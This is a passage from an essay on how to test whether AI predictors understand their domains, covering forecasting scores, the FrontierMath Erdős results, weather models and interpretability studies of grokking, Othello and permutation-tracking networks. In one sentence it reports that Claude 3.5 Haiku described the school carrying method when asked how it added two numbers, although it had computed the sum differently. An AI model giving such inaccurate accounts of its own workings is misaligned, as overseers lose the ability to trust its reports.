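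A forecaster can get a good Brier score by knowing only how often events occur. Suppose each question asks whether some change will happen within a month, and one in ten does. Always answering 10% scores 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but requires no knowledge of the individual events. A forecaster who can pick out a fifth of the questions that contains all the changes, and who answers 50% for those and 0% for the rest, scores 0.05. Since the base rate alone is enough to reach 0.09, only the further improvement to 0.05 is evidence of insight into the particular cases.

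Forecasters can also make excellent predictions while getting the causes wrong, as with the barometer. A better test of understanding would ask for the probability of the same event under several conditions, such as the probability that unemployment will rise if the central bank cuts interest rates and the probability that it will rise if the bank does not. But only one of these conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other answer directly.

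### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematicians can pose questions that nobody has answered when a model is trained, and a computer can check any answer found later. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 such questions into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it gets no credit for correctly guessing "true" or "false".

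Results reported in September 2026 covered five models, which had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and up to 72 hours of work. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five and the cost to more than $220,000. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 of these further attempts.

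One of the five solutions concerned sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931, Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works by constructing sets whose largest member falls below any given fraction of 2ⁿ as n grows. Its proof used matrices, and Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument in terms of geometric lattices.

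Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, ran these tests itself, and an independent Lean checker accepted the proofs, which is much stronger verification than a company's announcement. A checker can establish that a proof is correct, but not that its central idea is new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that people had overlooked. They distinguished three arguments among Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture, so at least its success there did not depend on finding a single trick.

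SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had in fact found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, so the problems were quite possibly not new to it. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", but he described ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026 as "big news", although none had been peer reviewed when the outlet reported them.

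Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. None of the solutions existed at the training cutoffs of the models Epoch had evaluated. The total still isn't comparable with Astra's two out of 68, because it combines work by different solvers under different conditions. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI complains that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results, so outsiders can check a proof without learning how many failures preceded it.

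### Magnitude, combination and problem

The cases differ in what was new and in what else could explain the outcome.

| Case | What was new | Outcome | What limits the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 storms, with no strong tropical storms in training | Magnitude, for that type of storm | Failure | One early model |
| The same storms, with strong ones in other oceans | Combination of strength and place | Partial success | Similar storms supplied much of the answer |
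| Record heat | Magnitude for the place, often familiar elsewhere | Better than the physics ensemble | A simple correction closes much of the gap |
| ATP and an altered pocket | Combination of a known protein and changed chemistry | Failure | The model has to place the ligand somewhere |
| Events after training | Date, and sometimes the situation | Depends on the model and question | Past frequencies can go a long way |
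| Open Erdős problems | Problem, under known rules of proof | A few successes | Known methods may be enough |

A failure is most informative when something that does capture the domain passes the same test. The altered pockets meet this condition, since a chemist would at least avoid putting two atoms in the same place. FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones shows that it had not learned principles from weak storms that carry over to strong ones. It could still have learned something about weak storms, just as an engineer can understand bridges and make mistakes about motion near the speed of light. Failure on an Erdős problem is hardly evidence that a system lacks understanding, because excellent mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 68.

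The order is nearly reversed for successes. A correct proof of a difficult open problem is the strongest evidence in the table, at least on an ability-based account of understanding, because neither stored answers nor a superficial cue could produce a long argument in which every step is valid. This evidence applies to a system that can search, test its work with Lean and try again, on problems that people had already found and stated. A good forecast of record heat is weaker evidence because a correction that uses no physics achieves some of the same improvement.

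Developers of weather models have good reason to remove this kind of novelty. Sun's and Zhang's groups both suggest adding extreme weather from physics-based simulations to the training data. If that works, people will get better warnings of unprecedented storms. But those storms will then resemble training cases, so a correct forecast of one will no longer show that the model can extrapolate from weaker storms.

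## Evidence from inside the model

New cases are scarce, but a tester can also examine how a predictor computes its answers. Two predictors can agree on every tested case and differ on an untested one. Wittgenstein's pupil and his teacher, for example, agree up to 1,000 and differ after that. A teacher who could read the pupil's rule would find the mistake without waiting for him to count that far. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read the rules of trained networks in this way.

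Examining a model's internals can reveal faults that ordinary testing is likely to miss. If a game-playing program goes wrong in one position out of 10,000, a test on 1,000 random positions would miss the fault about 90% of the time. Someone who found the faulty rule in the program could construct a position that exposes it.

### Addition on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Their clock has 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of these numbers and tested it on the rest.

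The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the rest. The researchers kept training it on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

By examining the weights (the strengths of the network's connections), Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by adding angles:

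- It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a fixed whole number. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
- It combines the angles of the two numbers with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
- It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the c with the highest total.

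With k = 14, for example, the number 100 turns a dial through 12.389 full turns and the number 50 through 6.195. Whole turns don't change where the dial points, so the sum leaves it 0.584 of a turn from the start, the same position as for the number 37. One dial would be enough in principle, but some wrong answer would then score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five dials count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

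The researchers checked this account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse. Keeping only those five reduced its error measure by 70%, so the other frequencies had been slightly harmful.

They also followed the five frequencies through training. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually formed, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The network then lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, drove the change because the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

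A tester who saw only the answers at pass 8,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its data, even though a general method was already well developed. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to follow only because they had studied the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen.

The algorithm explains why the network is right about pairs it never saw, and it rules out a lucky shortcut. It supports few further predictions, because the researchers had already tested every remaining pair. Each of the 113 numbers also appeared in training, about 34 times in each position on average. If the researchers had withheld every pair containing 57, the network would have had no examples from which to learn an angle for 57, much as Marcus's networks had no examples of a final 1. The network also has not learned ordinary addition, since its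 answer to 60 + 60 is 7.

A different network with the same score may not use this algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The network received only a symbol for each square played and no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

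Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate. The researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This copy had never seen the move lists in the removed games, but it may have seen some of the boards, because different move lists can lead to the same board.

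To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, and more flexible nonlinear ones. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
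| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | not given | under 1% |

The untrained network is an important control because the move list determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself. The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, which shows that its success on the trained network came mostly from what the network had learned.

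The last row comes from a later paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which reports that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. The original linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect color. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

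Li, Hopkins and colleagues then changed the activations during a game until the probe showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted each illegal move the network predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Over a thousand cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. In another thousand cases, they created boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the network averaged 0.06 errors.

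No sequence of legal moves leads to these impossible boards, so they are certain to be absent from training, and nobody could run this extrapolation test from outside the model. The network still usually predicted the right moves, which is strong evidence that it uses the board when it chooses a move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examined seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also concluded that models trained on Othello moves learn the board.

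### How the network works out the board

A network can represent the board without having a general method for updating it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One is that if a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule does not depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result.

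The report's best guess is that the network also chooses moves using a collection of independent rules, though the report does not rule out a short general algorithm as well. A move can be made legal by any of 1,036 patterns of discs, and single neurons in three of the network's eight layers detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners are rarely available early in the game.

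In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rule-based neurons. In one layer, compact rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The researchers then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what the rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move.

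A reader of the 2024 report objected that a list of local checks may be an algorithm after all. A short program can check legal moves with a few nested loops, but a computer running it makes a long series of small checks. If the computer made them all at once, as a transformer does, they would look like unrelated rules. The network also has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it cannot replay a game one move at a time.

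This objection is persuasive about how the computation looks, but it does not show that the network's checks come from a short rule. The difference may hardly matter in this game, because a complete set of local rules gives the same answers as the general rule on every eight-by-eight board, and the network has no symbols for the squares of a larger one. The answers would differ where the set is incomplete, and the 2024 report suggests that these gaps may cause the network's rare illegal moves.

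Game-playing networks can use information about later moves as well as the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero internally represents the best moves for later turns. In some positions, its choice of the next move depends heavily on these representations.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

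*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) compares how well different mechanisms extrapolate, which the Othello studies do not. It uses a task like the game of following an object under shuffled cups. A language model receives up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and must give the order of the objects after each one.

Each model learned one of two mechanisms, and the researchers found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one after another. One mechanism, the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Because the groups double in size at each layer, seven layers are enough for 128 rearrangements.

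Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and a given rearrangement always takes an odd number of swaps or always takes an even number. Five objects have 120 possible orders, 60 of each kind. In the parity-associative algorithm, the model first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which eliminates half the orders, and then combines groups to choose among the rest.

Both kinds of model were accurate on new sequences up to roughly the length of the training sequences, so a test limited to those lengths would not have distinguished them. On longer sequences, the models with the associative algorithm generally remained accurate for longer. Those with the shortcut could still tell odd from even at lengths where they no longer gave the right order. In some cases, changing only the order of the training examples was enough to give two models different mechanisms.

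The researchers could also influence which mechanism a model learned. Models first trained only to classify the total as odd or even then learned the version with the shortcut. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) quotes Belinda Li, one of the researchers, as saying that heuristics used early in training become part of a model's mechanisms, and that such models tend to generalise worse.

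The associative algorithm works by repeated doubling, so the study's main model, which has twelve layers, could in principle use it to cover more than 4,000 rearrangements. But accuracy also dropped steeply not far beyond the training length. Finding a general algorithm inside a model therefore does not show that the model can carry it out on longer inputs.

It is also unclear whether language models use these mechanisms for ordinary text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by difficulty, from facts that never change once stated to unrestricted tracking of a finite set of states. Tracking five objects as they are shuffled belongs to the hardest class, while remembering where a character was born belongs to the easiest. A model may not need an elaborate algorithm for most of the text it processes.

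### Concepts, facts and principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses findings like these to argue that understanding in language models has three tiers. It starts from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. A model has it when one internal feature stands for, say, a particular bridge, however a text describes it.
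- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact mechanism, so the model no longer has to memorise them one by one.

The network that adds on a dial is a clear case of the third tier, and the Othello network's changing board fits the second. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the first with Anthropic's 2024 research on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found a feature that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest levels only for that bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

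Any system that predicts text well must have internal variables that correlate with what the text is about. The intervention matters because it shows that this variable also affects what the model writes. The finding is narrow evidence about unseen states, though. It suggests that the model will recognise the bridge in a new description, but not that it can predict how the bridge would behave in an earthquake.

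Beckmann and Queloz stress that higher tiers do not replace lower ones, and that a single model can use general mechanisms and crude shortcuts side by side. For example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the rough size of the answer, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the standard school method of carrying the one.

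This method is hard to classify as either a general rule or a set of shortcuts. The step for final digits resembles a small lookup table, but it works for any two numbers with those endings. The whole method works on new sums only if the rough estimate is accurate enough to select the right number ending in 5. A tester who knows this can try larger numbers, for which the estimate may be too imprecise.

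### What internal evidence can miss

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. In the permutation study, a probe of some models with the associative algorithm could detect whether the number of swaps was odd or even, but only at the last layer. By then the model had computed the final order, which determines whether the number is odd or even, so it did not need the shortcut. Someone who probed only the last layer might still have concluded that the model used one.

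Interventions, such as those on the Othello board, are better evidence that a model uses the information it encodes. Li, Guo and Andreas replaced activations from one sequence with activations from another and recorded which replacements changed the answer. But they describe the patterns they found as necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, so a model could show the right pattern and still compute its answers somewhat differently.

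An intervention also provides evidence only about the range of inputs on which researchers try it. A model may use one mechanism for short sequences and another for long ones, or switch mechanisms when the subject changes. There are hints that the Othello network has several ways to predict legal moves near the end of a game.

Even a well-established internal model may be useful for only some kinds of question. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale of models proposed by Jacob Andreas, a co-author of the permutation study. A lookup table is at the bottom. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. On this scale, the Othello network's board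 is at least an orrery, since it changes with every move. Mitchell knows of little evidence that language models contain anything like a detailed causal simulator.

The internal evidence for large models is also very incomplete. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain even a one-layer network that adds two numbers. Researchers found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a few separate features. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a debate over whether such tools discover the features a model uses. Some of the features these tools find fail on new data, and others may be statistical artefacts. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

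### When the inside and the test disagree

If a model appears to contain a general mechanism but fails on some kind of state, the failure is decisive evidence of what the model can do there. A model that uses the associative algorithm can still give wrong answers about very long sequences, and the taxi model with a good map of Manhattan still got lost on long rides. But internal evidence can explain a failure and so suggest a remedy.

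The evidence can also disagree in the other direction, when a model passes but seems to rely on many local rules. The pass still counts, but it is weaker evidence about other states, as in any case of what Freeborn calls fractured understanding. A tester who has found the rules can use them to choose harder cases. For the Othello network, these would include positions where the rule about A4 gives the wrong owner and later layers have little chance to correct it.

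Internal evidence is more trustworthy when it explains more of the system's behaviour. In the addition network, sums of five cosine waves account for 95% of the variation in the outputs, and the network works at least as well when researchers remove everything else. If such a network gave a few wrong answers, the cause would more likely be noise or unfinished training than a missing rule. A single feature in a large language model explains far less, so a direct test on the states that matter is usually better evidence. On a model-based account of understanding, though, proof that a system retrieves every answer from a table would outweigh any number of correct answers.

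Evidence from a model's internals and evidence from its behavior are strongest when researchers use one to make a risky prediction about the other. Singh and colleagues used their rules to predict which moves would become less likely when they switched off certain neurons. Researchers could also use a model's mechanism to predict which unseen states it should get wrong, then test it on those states. If the model fails on them and succeeds on similar states that the mechanism can handle, the researchers have good reason to think they have found how it makes its predictions.
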